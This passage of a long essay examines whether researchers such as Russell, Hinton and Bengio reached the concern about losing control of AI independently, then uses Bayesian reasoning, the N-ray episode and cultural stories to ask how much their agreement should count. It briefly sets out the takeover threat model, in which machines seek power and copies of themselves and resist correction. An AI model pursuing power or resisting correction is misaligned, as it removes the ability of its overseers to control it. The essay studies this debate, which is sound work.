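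Hinton left Google that May so he could speak freely. He told the *New York Times* that a few people had believed machines could become smarter than humans, but that he had thought this was 30 to 50 years away or more. He told *MIT Technology Review* that large language models had changed his mind. The human brain has about 100 trillion connections and the largest models had at most about a trillion, yet he said GPT-4 knew far more than any one person. He concluded that the models might have a better way of learning than the brain does.

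He was also struck by how easily digital machines share knowledge. To pass on what they have learned, people have to put it into words, and the listener has to learn it again. Ten thousand copies of the same model can each train on different material and then combine the changes to their connections, so that every copy gains what any of them has learned.

Turing had pointed to a similar advantage in his 1951 lecture, but the resemblance is weak evidence that Hinton borrowed from him. Anyone who compares computers with brains will notice that a computer's contents can outlast the machine and pass to another, and Hinton had spent his last years at Google on hardware that would give up this advantage to save power. His argument that machines will surpass people rests on his own work, and he has a strong claim to have reached it independently.

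The rest of Hinton's concern is older than 2023, and he already had some of it when he met Bostrom. A *New Yorker* reporter watched the two talk at a Royal Society meeting in London in 2015. Hinton did not expect human-level AI before 2070 and was more worried that governments would use AI to terrorise people. When the reporter asked whether people could control such a machine, he answered that there was "not a good track record" of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. So he already believed that correction might fail, but thought that a later generation would face the problem. Because Bostrom was in the room, we cannot rule out that transhumanist networks influenced this belief. In 2023 Hinton also warned that machines would want more power and more copies of themselves because these help with almost any goal. This is Omohundro's argument, although a person could reach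 it by thinking about any ambitious plan.

Bengio's contacts are better documented. He signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter on AI research in 2015, as Hinton did, and spoke at its Asilomar conference in 2017. That year Open Philanthropy gave his Montreal institute and colleagues at McGill University $2.4 million for AI safety research. In 2019 he recommended Russell's *Human Compatible* on its cover as essential reading about machines that "do what we ask but not what we really intend". He therefore accepted goal mismatch as a serious problem, in words close to Wiener's, four years before he became known for warning about it.

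For most of that time he did not think it urgent. In a 2016 interview he said he was more worried about the misuse of AI than about computers taking over the world. In March 2023 he signed another open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which asked laboratories to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4. He wrote on his blog that April that he probably would not have signed it a year earlier, and that an unexpected acceleration in AI had changed his opinion.

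This account differs from Gebru's recollection that Bengio changed suddenly after he talked to Tegmark, who leads the institute. Both can be true, because the conversation may have persuaded Bengio to act on something he had noticed for himself. But Tegmark cannot have given him the idea in 2023, because Bengio had known about it for years. Bengio is also not a neutral witness, since most scientists would rather believe that evidence changed their minds than that a campaigner did.

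The grant to Bengio's institute is hard to interpret. It arrived six years before he publicly changed his position, so on dates alone he does worse than Russell on the funding test. But if the grant had bought his opinion, he would likely have expressed it before 2023. More probably, it brought a few students and visitors who cared about the subject into his laboratory, and he heard the arguments from them.

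Hinton and Bengio can't be treated as independent of each other either. They have known each other for decades and shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun. They were also looking at the same models in the same few months.

LeCun is a useful comparison here, as Arthur Samuel was for Wiener. He had worked as a young researcher in Hinton's laboratory, later worked with Bengio, signed the 2015 letter and attended the Asilomar conference. He saw the same models they did, but in June 2023 he told the BBC that fears of a takeover were "preposterously ridiculous". Contact with both the networks and the evidence was therefore not enough to convince everyone.

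### First idea and later confidence

Russell asked about the consequences of success in AI in 1995, before he encountered the transhumanist network. By 2009 he had a much better argument from Omohundro and Yudkowsky, and he spoke with growing confidence as he met people who agreed. Hinton and Bengio, by contrast, had known the argument for years, partly through people like Bostrom and Russell, and became confident when they saw what their own methods could do.

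Asking whether someone "got it from the transhumanists" is therefore too simple. People can learn of a danger from a movement and later find their own reasons to believe it is real, as a doctor might first hear of a disease from a campaigner and then see it in patients. They can also suspect a danger on their own and become certain of it among colleagues who agree, because agreement feels like confirmation even when the colleagues have no new evidence.

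A useful record for each person would therefore include at least the date they first stated the claim and the date they began to act on it. Russell stated it in 1995 and began to act on it in about 2013. Bengio had stated it, for goal mismatch, by 2019 and began to act on it in 2023. A historian who used only the later dates would conclude that all three men belonged to one wave of alarm after 2012, and would miss that Russell had stated the claim much earlier.

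### When people sign together

Any independence these researchers had ended when they began to write together. In May 2023 Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Later that year the three co-wrote, with others, a paper on managing extreme AI risks.

The practice has since spread to the companies. In July 2026 employees signed a joint letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In September 2026 Hinton and Bengio published a paper with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others. Such documents matter politically because they show that people with competing employers are willing to say the same thing in public, but they give a historian very little help in judging independence. Somebody drafts the text, others ask for changes, and the final wording is what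 everyone can accept, so it doesn't show which signatory reasoned their way to which claim. People may also sign because they trust a name already on the list, so the number of signatures doesn't show how many people reached the concern independently.

Employees of an AI company have even more in common. They use the same internal models, read the same test results and eat lunch together. That may make them better informed than outsiders. But a surprising result in one laboratory could alarm hundreds of them at once, and their letter would then be based on a single observation.

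A joint statement doesn't affect the independence of what its signatories wrote earlier, such as Russell's 1995 section. But anything Russell, Hinton or Bengio has said since 2023 should not count as a new case, because they have worked on the same text. To judge whether the signatories of the 2026 letter reached the concern independently, one would need an earlier dated statement from each of them, and most will never have published one.

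### Grades

The table grades each case by its relation to the transhumanist networks. "Separate" means only that no link to them is known for that claim, and "at most" means the same as in the table for the four earlier authors. A dash means that the researcher did not make the claim at that date.

| Case | Surpassing | Goal mismatch | Failed correction | Catastrophe | Confidence | Account favoured |
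|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weld and Etzioni, 1994 | – | Common-source: Asimov | – | – | Medium | Mainstream science, for one claim |
| Russell, 1995 to 2003 | Common-source: fiction, Moravec | Separate, on a small scale | Common-source, as a question only | Common-source: fiction, Moravec | Medium | Mainstream science |
| Russell, from 2009 | As before | Prompted | Prompted | Prompted | High | Both |
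| Omohundro, 2008 | Prompted | Prompted | Prompted | Prompted | Medium | Transhumanist networks |
| Hinton, 2023 | Separate | Prompted at most | Prompted at most | Prompted at most | Low, except for surpassing | Mainstream science, with some influence from the networks |
| Bengio, 2023 | Separate | Prompted, partly through Russell | Prompted | Prompted | Medium | Both |

None of these researchers can be shown to have combined the four claims before encountering the networks' version of them. Russell came closest. By 2003, he and Norvig had described in print a machine that defeats its owner's purpose by doing what the owner rewards. They had also listed the end of the human race among the possible results of success in AI, but in a different chapter.

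## How much should independent agreement raise confidence in a concern?

Even if historians found enough letters and notebooks to grade every case in the last two sections with certainty, a reader would know who had reached the control concern independently, but not how much that should change her mind. Probability theory has a rule for this, which is simple when the opinions are independent but much harder to apply when people have read the same books or each other's work.

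### What one opinion is worth

The rule is Bayes' theorem, and it is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 10 percent is the same as odds of 1 to 9. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its *likelihood ratio* (LR), which is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. When n people have given their opinions,

posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

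The prior odds are the odds the reader would give before hearing from anyone, and the posterior odds are the ones she should give afterwards.

Agreement among several people can make an unlikely claim probable, even if none of them is very reliable. Suppose, for illustration, that a person who thinks about the control concern raises the alarm with probability 0.6 if the concern is sound and 0.3 if it is not. Each alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 2. A reader who starts with 10 percent confidence in the concern should move to odds of 2 to 9 after one alarm, which is 18 percent. Her confidence should rise to 31 percent after a second alarm, 47 after a third, 64 after a fourth and 78 after a fifth.

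The multiplication is correct only if the opinions are independent *given the truth*, meaning that once we know whether the concern is sound, learning one person's opinion doesn't help us predict another's. Opinions that meet this condition can still be correlated. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) gives the example of two competent jurors. If one thinks the defendant is guilty, the other probably does too, because both are responding to the defendant's actual guilt. This correlation doesn't invalidate the multiplication, and without it the jurors' opinions would be useless as evidence.

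The ratio measures how well a person's alarms track the truth, so sincerity and eminence matter only if they affect how well they do. Someone who sees disaster everywhere might raise the alarm with probability 0.95 if the concern is sound and 0.90 if it is not. Five such people, all fully independent, would increase the reader's confidence only from 10 to 13 percent.

Money can also push the ratio towards 1, by making one answer more likely whether or not it is true. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman cites a review of studies of new cancer drugs. It found that 38 percent of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. A favourable conclusion from a company-sponsored study is therefore weak evidence for the drug. A reader has some reason to similarly discount the views of a researcher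 who depends on grants to study AI risk, and of one whose employer sells AI and would like to hear that it is safe.

### People who were not alarmed

Confidence in a concern should fall when people consider it and are not alarmed, just as it rises when they are. On the same numbers, a person who thinks the matter over stays calm with probability 0.4 if the concern is sound and 0.7 if it is not, a ratio of 0.57. Three such people would lower a reader's confidence after five alarms from 78 percent to 40 percent. The clearest early example of someone who considered the concern and stayed calm is Arthur Samuel, who had built a learning machine and argued in print that Wiener was wrong.

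The reader's confidence should therefore depend on what share of the people who considered the question became alarmed. She should expect that share to be 60 percent if the concern is sound and 30 percent if it isn't. If five of eleven people became alarmed, the share is 45 percent, halfway between the two, and her confidence in the concern is 11 percent, almost the same as before.

A list that contains only alarms may provide no evidence that a concern is sound. If exactly five people had ever considered the matter and all five raised the alarm, that result would be 32 times as probable with a sound concern as with an unsound one. But suppose a hundred people had considered it, and someone searched their writings and collected five alarms. The search would almost certainly find five in either case, because even an unsound concern would have alarmed about thirty people. The ratio is then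 1, and the reader's confidence should stay at 10 percent. The commenter who called Muehlhauser's timeline cherry-picked was making this objection, though without calculating the ratio.

Silence is harder to weigh than open disagreement, because many people who worried about machines may never have published anything about it. If only half of those who become alarmed say so, a person who has considered the concern stays silent with probability 0.7 if it is sound and 0.85 if it is not. That gives a ratio of 0.82, much closer to 1 than the ratio for a stated objection. Ten silent people would still lower the reader's confidence from 78 percent to 34 percent, provided all ten had thought about the question. The silence of someone who never thought about it has a ratio of 1 and should not affect the calculation. For most computer scientists of the 1950s, nobody can now tell whether they had considered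 it.

### Followers

So far everyone in the example has thought alone. Goldman instead imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, and asks whether the number of followers makes the guru's opinion more credible.

The answer comes from splitting the evidence into two parts. The likelihood ratio for a leader and a follower who agree is

[P(leader alarmed | sound) / P(leader alarmed | unsound)] × [P(follower alarmed | leader alarmed, sound) / P(follower alarmed | leader alarmed, unsound)]

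where P(A | B) is the probability of A given B. A blind follower joins in with probability 1 whether the concern is sound or not, so the second bracket is 1/1 and drops out. One alarm with four pure copies is worth exactly as much as one alarm, and the reader stays at 18 percent. The followers are no less accurate than the guru, since they are right whenever he is. They add nothing because the reader already knew what they would say.

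The result holds even if the follower sometimes disagrees with the leader. A follower may agree 80 percent of the time or 40 percent, but if the rate is the same for sound and unsound concerns, the bracket is still 1. Goldman calls such a person a *non-discriminating reflector*. The follower's agreement adds evidence only if it is more likely when the leader is right than when the leader is wrong.

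Someone who learned of an idea from another person can meet this condition. Goldman describes a listener who hears the leader's reasons, thinks of objections that had not occurred to the leader, and accepts the conclusion only after finding that the objections fail. The grade *prompted* covers such cases. If the listener would agree with probability 0.9 when the concern is sound and 0.6 when it is not, her agreement has a ratio of 1.5. It raises the reader's confidence from 18 percent to 25 percent, while a second alarm from someone who had thought alone would raise it to 31 percent. So even if Wiener gave Good the idea that a machine needs the right purpose, Good's agreement still adds some evidence because he made his own argument about failed correction.

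#### Good judges of experts

David Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, objects that even people who simply repeat an expert can add evidence. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain his example of a weather forecaster. Sensible people who know the forecaster's record believe him when he predicts a cold day. They may know nothing about weather and still be good at picking forecasters, so their trust gives a newcomer reason to listen to this one.

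Coady is right about the example, and a calculation shows how far it goes. Suppose the reader thinks that a man who warns about AI is equally likely to be an expert or a crank. An expert would raise the alarm with probability 0.8 if the concern is sound and 0.2 if it is not, while a crank would raise it with probability 0.4 in either case. Together these average out to the 0.6 and 0.3 used so far, so his alarm on its own takes her to 18 percent. Then a woman who knows nothing about machines repeats his warning. She would believe 90 percent of experts but only 30 percent of cranks. The probability of both his alarm and her endorsement is

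- if the concern is sound: ½ × 0.8 × 0.9 + ½ × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.42
- if it is not: ½ × 0.2 × 0.9 + ½ × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.15

The ratio is 2.8, which takes the reader to 24 percent.

This is consistent with Goldman's algebra, because the woman does not meet his definition of a non-discriminating reflector. She is more likely to endorse a true alarm than a false one, since true alarms come more often from experts. But her endorsement is evidence about the man, not about machines, so even a thousand people like her could at most convince the reader that he is an expert. An expert's alarm has a ratio of 4, which gives a probability of 31 percent. A large following therefore matters most when the leader is obscure, and hardly at all when the reader already knows how good he is.

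Coady also sees some truth in Goldman's principle, and uses the economics of *information cascades* to explain it. In a cascade, people set aside their own information because so many others have already chosen. If two respected people have signed a statement, a third may sign it despite private doubts. A fourth person then sees three signatures, and nobody else learns of the third person's doubts, even though they were evidence.

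#### Copying in an exam

In 2013, Jennifer Lackey went further than Coady and argued that philosophers don't need the rule that wholly dependent opinions add nothing, at least among people who are equally well informed and equally rational. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* explains Lackey's argument with a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer. If Chad checked the answer before he copied it, he has added something. If he checked only that Beth is good at logic, he has added a little, as Coady's weather-watchers do. If he copied blindly, he was not thinking rationally, so we can dismiss his answer for that reason without mentioning dependence.

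Barnett answers with an example in which nobody is irrational. Dawn can tell a chicken's sex from the way it moves its head, and millions of other people can tell from its strut. Both methods are right 90 percent of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. A chicken walks by, and Dawn says it is female while the millions say it is male. An onlooker who can't use either method should think the two answers equally likely, because one method has failed on this chicken and either is equally likely to be the one. Although each of the millions looked at the bird and reasoned correctly, together they count as only one person because they all used the same method.

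Barnett holds that one opinion depends completely on another if learning the second would let you predict the first with certainty. This explains the chicken example better than Lackey's view does. It also applies to people who have never been in contact. Two thinkers on different continents who apply the same reasoning to the same premises will agree, so letters and reading lists can't by themselves settle how much an agreement is worth.

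Lackey's distinction is still useful for the historical cases. "Derived" describes where a person got an idea, not whether they checked it. Lukasiewicz repeated Good's sentence about ultraintelligent machines almost word for word. He may have thought hard about it beforehand, but the repetition doesn't show that he did, so a cautious reader would give his agreement a ratio only slightly above 1.

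### Partly dependent opinions

Most of the people in the last two sections are only partly independent of one another, so a reader needs a way to count each as a fraction of an independent thinker. *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* points out that philosophers who debate whether the number of people holding a view matters have not estimated how much dependence among those people weakens the evidence from their agreement.

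Decision theorists have a formula that can serve as a rough guide. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied sources that each estimate a quantity with some error. They found that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. To see why, suppose n people estimate the length of a bridge, and each person's error has a variance (its average squared size) of σ². If the errors are unrelated, the average of the n estimates has a variance of σ²/n. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, that variance rises to

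σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

Fully independent people would do equally well if there were only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

of them. This is the *effective number*. As n grows, it approaches 1/ρ and never passes it, so with a correlation of 0.5 no crowd, however large, is worth more than two independent people.

For five people with a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 5/3, or about 1.7. If we treat their five alarms as 1.7 independent ones and raise the likelihood ratio of 2 to that power, the odds grow by a factor of 3.2. A reader who starts at 10 percent then ends at about 26 percent, compared with 78 percent if all five alarms were independent. The table repeats the calculation for other correlations, using the same prior.

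| Correlation ρ | Five people are worth | Confidence after five alarms | A hundred people are worth | Confidence after a hundred alarms | Ceiling 1/ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 78% | 100 | over 99.9% | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 57% | 9.2 | 98% | 10 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 39% | 3.9 | 62% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 26% | 2.0 | 30% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 19% | 1.1 | 19% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 18% | 1 | 18% | 1 |

When people's judgments are highly correlated, the agreement of another ninety-five people adds almost no evidence. Someone with a different background would add more than further signatures would. This applies to the joint letter that employees of AI companies signed in July 2026, because many of the signers may have got the concern from the same few sources.

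Sceptics can depend on each other too. If the three calm people in the earlier example also have a correlation of 0.5, they count as only 1.5 independent people, and they lower the confidence produced by five independent alarms from 78 percent to 61 percent instead of 40. It would be unfair to discount alarmed people who went to the same meetings but not calm people who trained in the same laboratories.

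#### Why the formula is only rough

The effective number describes the average of numerical estimates, and an alarm is a yes or a no. Using it as an exponent is a shortcut that no theorem supports. For yes-or-no opinions, the right answer depends on how the correlation arose. Here are two ways in which five people could each raise the alarm with probability 0.6 or 0.3, as before, and have a correlation of exactly 0.5:

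- A coin toss decides whether all five repeat a single opinion or all five think for themselves. Five alarms then have a ratio of 2.2, and the reader ends at 20 percent.
- Each person separately has a 71 percent chance of repeating the opinion of a teacher they all had, and otherwise thinks alone. Five alarms then have a ratio of 3.4, and the reader ends at 27 percent.

The shortcut gives 26 percent, which is close to the second answer but too high for the first. In the first case, five people who think for themselves would seldom all agree, so their unanimity suggests that they were repeating one opinion.

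Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, give a similar warning using the example of doctors who agree on a diagnosis. The doctors may have read the same test results, trained at the same school or talked to each other. Any of these could produce the same correlation, but they would lead to different results in other circumstances. A new test would help if the first was faulty, but doctors with the same faulty training would misread the new one too. Pilditch and colleagues report that ordinary people tend to overlook how redundant two opinions are when both rely on the same evidence, though they seem to do better with shared backgrounds.

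They also argue that the standard tools for such calculations fail when people talk in networks, where A has heard from B, who has heard from C, who once heard from A. AI researchers since 1990 are such a network. Any precise figure for how many independent opinions they amount to is a guess, and the table is best read as showing that modest correlations matter a lot.

### Causes that everyone shares

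People who have never met can still hold dependent opinions, because the same thing may have influenced them all. Dietrich and Spiekermann examine this problem in the jury theorem of the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. In the theorem, every juror has the same probability of being right, above one half, and the jurors' opinions are independent given the truth. A larger jury is then more likely to reach the right verdict by majority, and its chance of doing so approaches certainty as it grows.

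Dietrich and Spiekermann think the conditions for this kind of independence are rarely met. In one of their examples, sunny weather makes every juror see more good in the defendant. The jurors don't influence each other, but even if we already know the defendant is innocent, one juror's vote of "innocent" is evidence of sunshine, which makes another "innocent" vote more likely. Shared evidence can have the same effect. If a team of doctors relies on a pregnancy test that gives a false negative, they will probably all reach the wrong conclusion.

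They assume independence only after holding fixed the truth and everything that influenced more than one person. They call a problem *easy* if those shared influences make each person more likely to be right than wrong, and *hard* if they make each person more likely to be wrong. In their simplest version, each person is right with probability p on an easy problem and 1 − p on a hard one. As the group grows, the chance that the majority is right approaches the chance that the problem is easy, rather than certainty.

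Suppose that 70 percent of problems are easy, and that a person is right 60 percent of the time on easy problems (p = 0.6) and 40 percent of the time on hard ones. One person is then right 54 percent of the time overall (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54). Under Condorcet's assumptions, the majority of 1,001 such people would be right more than 99 percent of the time. Under Dietrich and Spiekermann's assumptions, the majority would be right about 70 percent of the time, and adding a million more people would not raise that above 70 percent.

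The warnings about AI have shared influences of this kind. Butler, Turing and Wiener all lived in a culture where people told stories about servants who turn on their masters, and Turing and Wiener also shared the young theory of computation. These influences would remain whatever archival research showed about who met whom. Many warnings are good evidence if the shared stories and theories pointed people in the right direction, but the warnings may all be wrong if those influences misled people, and we can't find out which by counting warnings.

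Goldman similarly thinks a small group can outweigh a larger rival group if its members are more reliable and more independent of each other. He would not advise a newcomer to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, because he thinks creationists rely more on their leaders' opinions. By the same reasoning, a few early thinkers with different starting points could count for more than a large field of people who trained together, but a few well-placed sceptics could also outweigh a list of famous people who share the concern.

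### What the thinkers agreed about

The calculations so far have treated "the concern is sound" as a single claim and counted every alarm as evidence for it. This gives the early thinkers' agreement too much weight. Wiener had a draughts program to go on, and neither he nor Good could examine a machine that was generally more capable than a person. They could work out what would happen if machines outperformed people, pursued fixed goals and acted too fast for their owners to follow. Their agreement is evidence that the conclusion follows from those assumptions, but much weaker evidence that anyone would build such machines.

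The result changes a great deal when the reader judges the argument and its premises separately. Suppose she gives a 50 percent chance that the argument is compelling, meaning that the conclusion follows from the premises, and a separate 20 percent chance that the premises are true. If the concern is sound only when both hold, she again starts at 10 percent. Five independent thinkers now find the argument compelling, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. This raises her confidence in the argument from 50 percent to 97 percent, but they know no more about the future than she does, so her confidence in the premises stays at 20 percent. Her confidence in the concern therefore rises to 19 percent, compared with 78 percent when she assumed that the same five thinkers were responding to the truth of the whole concern.

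No number of additional thinkers of this kind could raise her confidence above 20 percent. As with Barnett's chickens, people who apply the same method to the same bird add no evidence after the first. Different arguments would help more. For example, a mistake in Wiener's argument from speed need not affect Good's argument from cunning, or the reverse. But both arguments assume that machines will become very capable, and if that is false, both fail.

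Hinton and Bengio, by contrast, had language models to examine by 2023. Their conclusion that machines were learning faster than they had expected was evidence for one premise, that machines will surpass people. If it doubled a reader's confidence in the premises from 20 percent to 40, it would also double her confidence in the concern, which is more than any number of agreeing philosophers could do. Their evidence has less to do with whether such machines would resist correction.

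A reader who can't judge the premises herself can still indirectly assess the people who do, for example by their track records. Goldman calls a statement *esoteric* if only experts can tell whether it is true, but a statement can stop being esoteric with time. In 2000, only an astronomer could have said whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether there is one. People who have often been right about such things deserve more trust about the next one, and Goldman thinks such track records may be the best evidence a newcomer can get. Smaller predictions about AI, such as how soon a machine will pass a given test, can build up a track record, but the main prediction can't, because nobody would be left to check it if machines destroyed humanity.

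Agreement that something could happen is also different from agreement on how likely it is. In 1959 Good allowed for both utopia and extermination but gave no odds. Suppose the five thinkers all believe that advanced machines carry a one in twenty chance of catastrophe, and that the reader would otherwise think the chance negligible. If their agreement makes her 78 percent confident that they are right, her estimate should be 0.78 × 0.05, or about 4 percent. Further independent agreement with the same view could raise her estimate to at most 5 percent.

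## Can independent thinkers converge on an error?

Independent agreement is weak evidence if whatever led the thinkers to agree also misled them. Merton generally saw safety as well as truth in numbers of similar discoveries, but in 1963 he admitted, in brackets and without an example, that people had occasionally reached errors independently.

Joseph Priestley and Carl Scheele separately discovered oxygen in the 1770s, and both misunderstood it. Both believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, which does not exist, and they explained the new gas as one that readily absorbs it. Their agreement was good evidence that the gas existed but not that phlogiston did, because both men had been taught the phlogiston theory.

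Merton argued that scientists who live far apart make the same discovery because much the same social and intellectual forces act on them all. By the same reasoning, misleading forces can produce the same mistake in several places at once.

### The rays that were not there

Physicists in 1903 had good reason to expect new kinds of radiation, since they had discovered radio waves, X-rays and radioactivity in the previous fifteen years. René Blondlot, a professor at Nancy in eastern France, was a skilled experimenter who had measured the speed of radio waves and won two prizes from the Academy of Sciences. He wanted to know whether X-rays are polarised, meaning that their vibrations favour one direction. His detector was a tiny electric spark that he expected to brighten when X-rays reached it at the right angle, and he judged the brightness by eye. The spark seemed to brighten where no X-rays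 should have been. On 23 March 1903 he announced a new kind of light, which he later named N-rays after Nancy.

Bloch (1986), in *René Blondlot et les rayons N*, counts 26 publications by Blondlot in under three years. About a hundred other researchers wrote nearly 300 articles. They reported that N-rays passed through wood and metal foil and came from the sun, heated pebbles and plants. Augustin Charpentier, a professor of medical physics at Nancy, reported detecting them from muscles and nerves, and thought he could trace the outline of a living heart. Some of these researchers claimed to have made parts of the discovery first.

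The historian Roberto de Andrade Martins gives a more exact count of the research papers in *Os “Raios N” de René Blondlot*. His monthly figures, taken from a 1907 bibliography, add up to 122 papers for the rays and 49 against from January 1903 to January 1906. By the end of June 1904, the count was 93 for and 27 against. A reader who judged by the number of experts on each side would have believed in N-rays with some confidence.

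Robert Wood, an American physicist who had failed to detect N-rays in his own laboratory, visited Blondlot in 1904 and described the visit in a letter to *Nature* that September. *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?* reprints the letter (Hines, 1996). Wood first asked the observers to call out when he put his hand in the path of the rays. They reported changes while his hand was still, and their reports were unrelated to its movements.

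The next experiment used an aluminium prism, which the experimenters thought spread the rays into a spectrum. An observer moved a thin line of luminous paint across the spectrum and noted where it brightened. Wood removed the prism in the dark, and the observer still reported the same positions. He then asked whether he had placed the prism with its edge to the left or the right, and nobody answered correctly in three trials. Finally, his hosts told him that a steel file held near the eyes made a dim clock face easier to see. He secretly swapped the file for a piece of wood of the same size, and his colleague saw the clock just as well.

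Wood's failure to see the rays proved little, because his hosts could say, and did say, that his eyes were not sensitive enough. Removing the prism was a better test, because it should have changed the readings if the rays had caused them.

### Separate or prompted?

Every confirmation came after Blondlot's announcement, so none was independent. The confirmers knew what they were looking for and roughly how it should look. Several had also learned to see it from Blondlot himself. Eleuthère Mascart, a leading authority on optics, travelled to Nancy with Louis Cailletet and Jean Becquerel, and the three repeated the experiments with Blondlot. Blondlot's 1904 book also included a black card with 25 luminous spots so that readers could look for the effect at home.

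They did their own work, though, and reported what they believed they had seen. Two doctors in England wrote to *The Lancet* that they too had detected rays from muscles and nerves, and F. Hackett in Ireland reported measuring how much a luminous screen brightened. In the terms used earlier, their findings were prompted, and most of them shared a method, which was to look for very small changes in a faint light, in a dark room, while knowing what change to expect. A hundred people who use that method can all make the same mistake, like the millions of onlookers in Barnett's example who judge a chicken by its strut.

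Enrico Salvioni, a physicist in Messina, made the error at a distance and then caught it. He began with no doubt that N-rays existed and spent months looking for new effects before he saw his detector brighten at certain distances from a quartz lens. When he moved it in steps of a fraction of a millimetre, he found more and more bright points, until he had 50 or 60 in less than 20 centimetres. He still saw them when he turned off the lamp, took away the lens or blocked the path with lead. He concluded that his expectations were affecting what he saw, but he still did not say that the rays didn't exist.

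Blondlot wrote that only three or four of the many people to whom he had shown the effects could not see them. This count was misleading because most of the observers had watched the experiments with someone who could tell them what to look for. The physicists who failed to see the effects, among them Heinrich Rubens and Otto Lummer in Germany and John Burke in Cambridge, had tried elsewhere. Any failure could also be blamed on the observer rather than the rays. Blondlot advised observers to see the light source without looking straight at it, and according to Bloch, some of his circle said that fog had dulled the eyes of the English and beer those of the Germans.

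The N-ray affair was already collapsing when Wood published the letter usually credited with ending it. Papers supporting N-rays dropped from 17 in June 1904 to 10 in July and one in August, the month before his letter appeared. Summer holidays explain only part of this drop, since the Academy's journal normally shrank by about 40 percent in the third quarter. Martins also points to Salvioni's articles, to Charpentier's increasingly incredible claims, and to a campaign by Henri Piéron, a 23-year-old psychologist who edited a popular science journal and suspected that the observations were due to suggestion.

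Martins argues that nobody could have been sure from the evidence of the time that Blondlot's rays did not exist, and he objects to the usual portrayal of Blondlot as a fool. The best evidence for the rays was a set of photographs, which seemed not to depend on the observer's eyesight. Blondlot exposed one half of a plate to the spark with the rays and the other half to the spark without them. In 39 of 40 trials, the half with the rays came out darker, as he had predicted. But he switched between the halves by hand every five seconds, and whoever moved the plate knew which half was which. Wood suggested that exposing the favoured half for a fraction of a second too long each time would add up to the difference. He proposed using two sealed screens that looked the same, one containing wet paper, which was supposed to block the rays, and the other containing dry paper, so that the person exposing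 the plates would not know which was in place. According to Bloch, Blondlot refused to do any further experiments in front of independent judges.

### Stories about disobedient creations

Nobody who warned about machines before the 2020s had even faint evidence to misread, so a shared mistake would need another cause. Fiction is the obvious first candidate. In Jewish legend, a rabbi makes a clay servant, the golem, which runs wild in some versions. In Goethe's poem of 1797, a sorcerer's apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and then can't remember the word that stops it. The creature in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) turns on the man who made and abandoned him, and the robots in Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.* are artificial workers who revolt. Burden and colleagues describe the problem of making AI follow human values as a refinement of this old fear.

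Some of the influence is beyond dispute, since Turing named *Erewhon*, Wiener named the sorcerer's apprentice, and Weld and Etzioni named Asimov. But the stories make different points. Čapek took the word "robot" from the Czech for forced labour, and his robots rebel for much the same reasons as oppressed people do, so a reader can learn something about factories from them but hardly anything about machines. The apprentice's broom has no grievance and does what he told it to do, but he gave the order without knowing how to end it. People had plenty of real experience of orders that turned out badly, and if the story sums up that experience, it may have guided Wiener towards a correct conclusion.

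Growing up with stories like *Frankenstein* is not enough to make someone worry about AI. Hartree, Bowden and Samuel almost certainly knew the story, and none of them was alarmed.

The fear also resembles a religious belief. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Burden and colleagues quote, compared belief in a coming singularity with belief in the Rapture, when some Christians expect God to carry the faithful up to heaven. If the same pattern of thought influences beliefs about AI, it should affect the claim about machines surpassing humans more than the other three claims, and it should affect hopeful people like Kurzweil as much as frightened ones.

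#### Comparing cultures

If Western stories produced the concern, it should be rarer where people grow up with different stories. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study how people imagine intelligent machines, have gathered the material for this comparison. In *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019), they surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and found four hopes, each with a matching fear. For example, the hope of using machines to gain power over others goes with the fear that the machines will rise up.

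Their later collection, *Imagining AI* (2023), covers many more parts of the world and describes a wide range of expectations. Japan's most famous robot is Astro Boy, a comic-book hero from the 1950s who protects people. One contributor, Bing Song, connects a calmer attitude to AI in China with philosophical traditions that don't place humanity above the rest of nature.

This is fairly good evidence that stories affect what the public expects of machines. It is weaker evidence about whether they produced the concern in people who reasoned about it, partly because stories have spread between cultures. A theatre in Tokyo staged *R.U.R.* in 1924, and audiences nearly everywhere have seen *The Terminator*. China also has its own old story about an artificial man. In the *Liezi*, a Daoist classic, he flirts with a king's concubines, and his maker escapes execution only by taking him apart to prove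 that he is made of leather and wood.

Some prominent Chinese computer scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, have signed warnings about the loss of human control. People evidently don't need to have grown up in the West to find the argument convincing. But Yao signed alongside Bengio and Russell, so his agreement was at best prompted rather than independent. It is probably too late to run a better test, which would compare researchers who had the same technical training but grew up with different stories and had not yet read one another's work.

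### Human motives in machines

A second possible cause is the habit of seeing human motives where there are none. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box. All but one described the shapes as living beings, usually people, with quarrels and fears. The same habit can easily make a machine that answers questions seem to want power.

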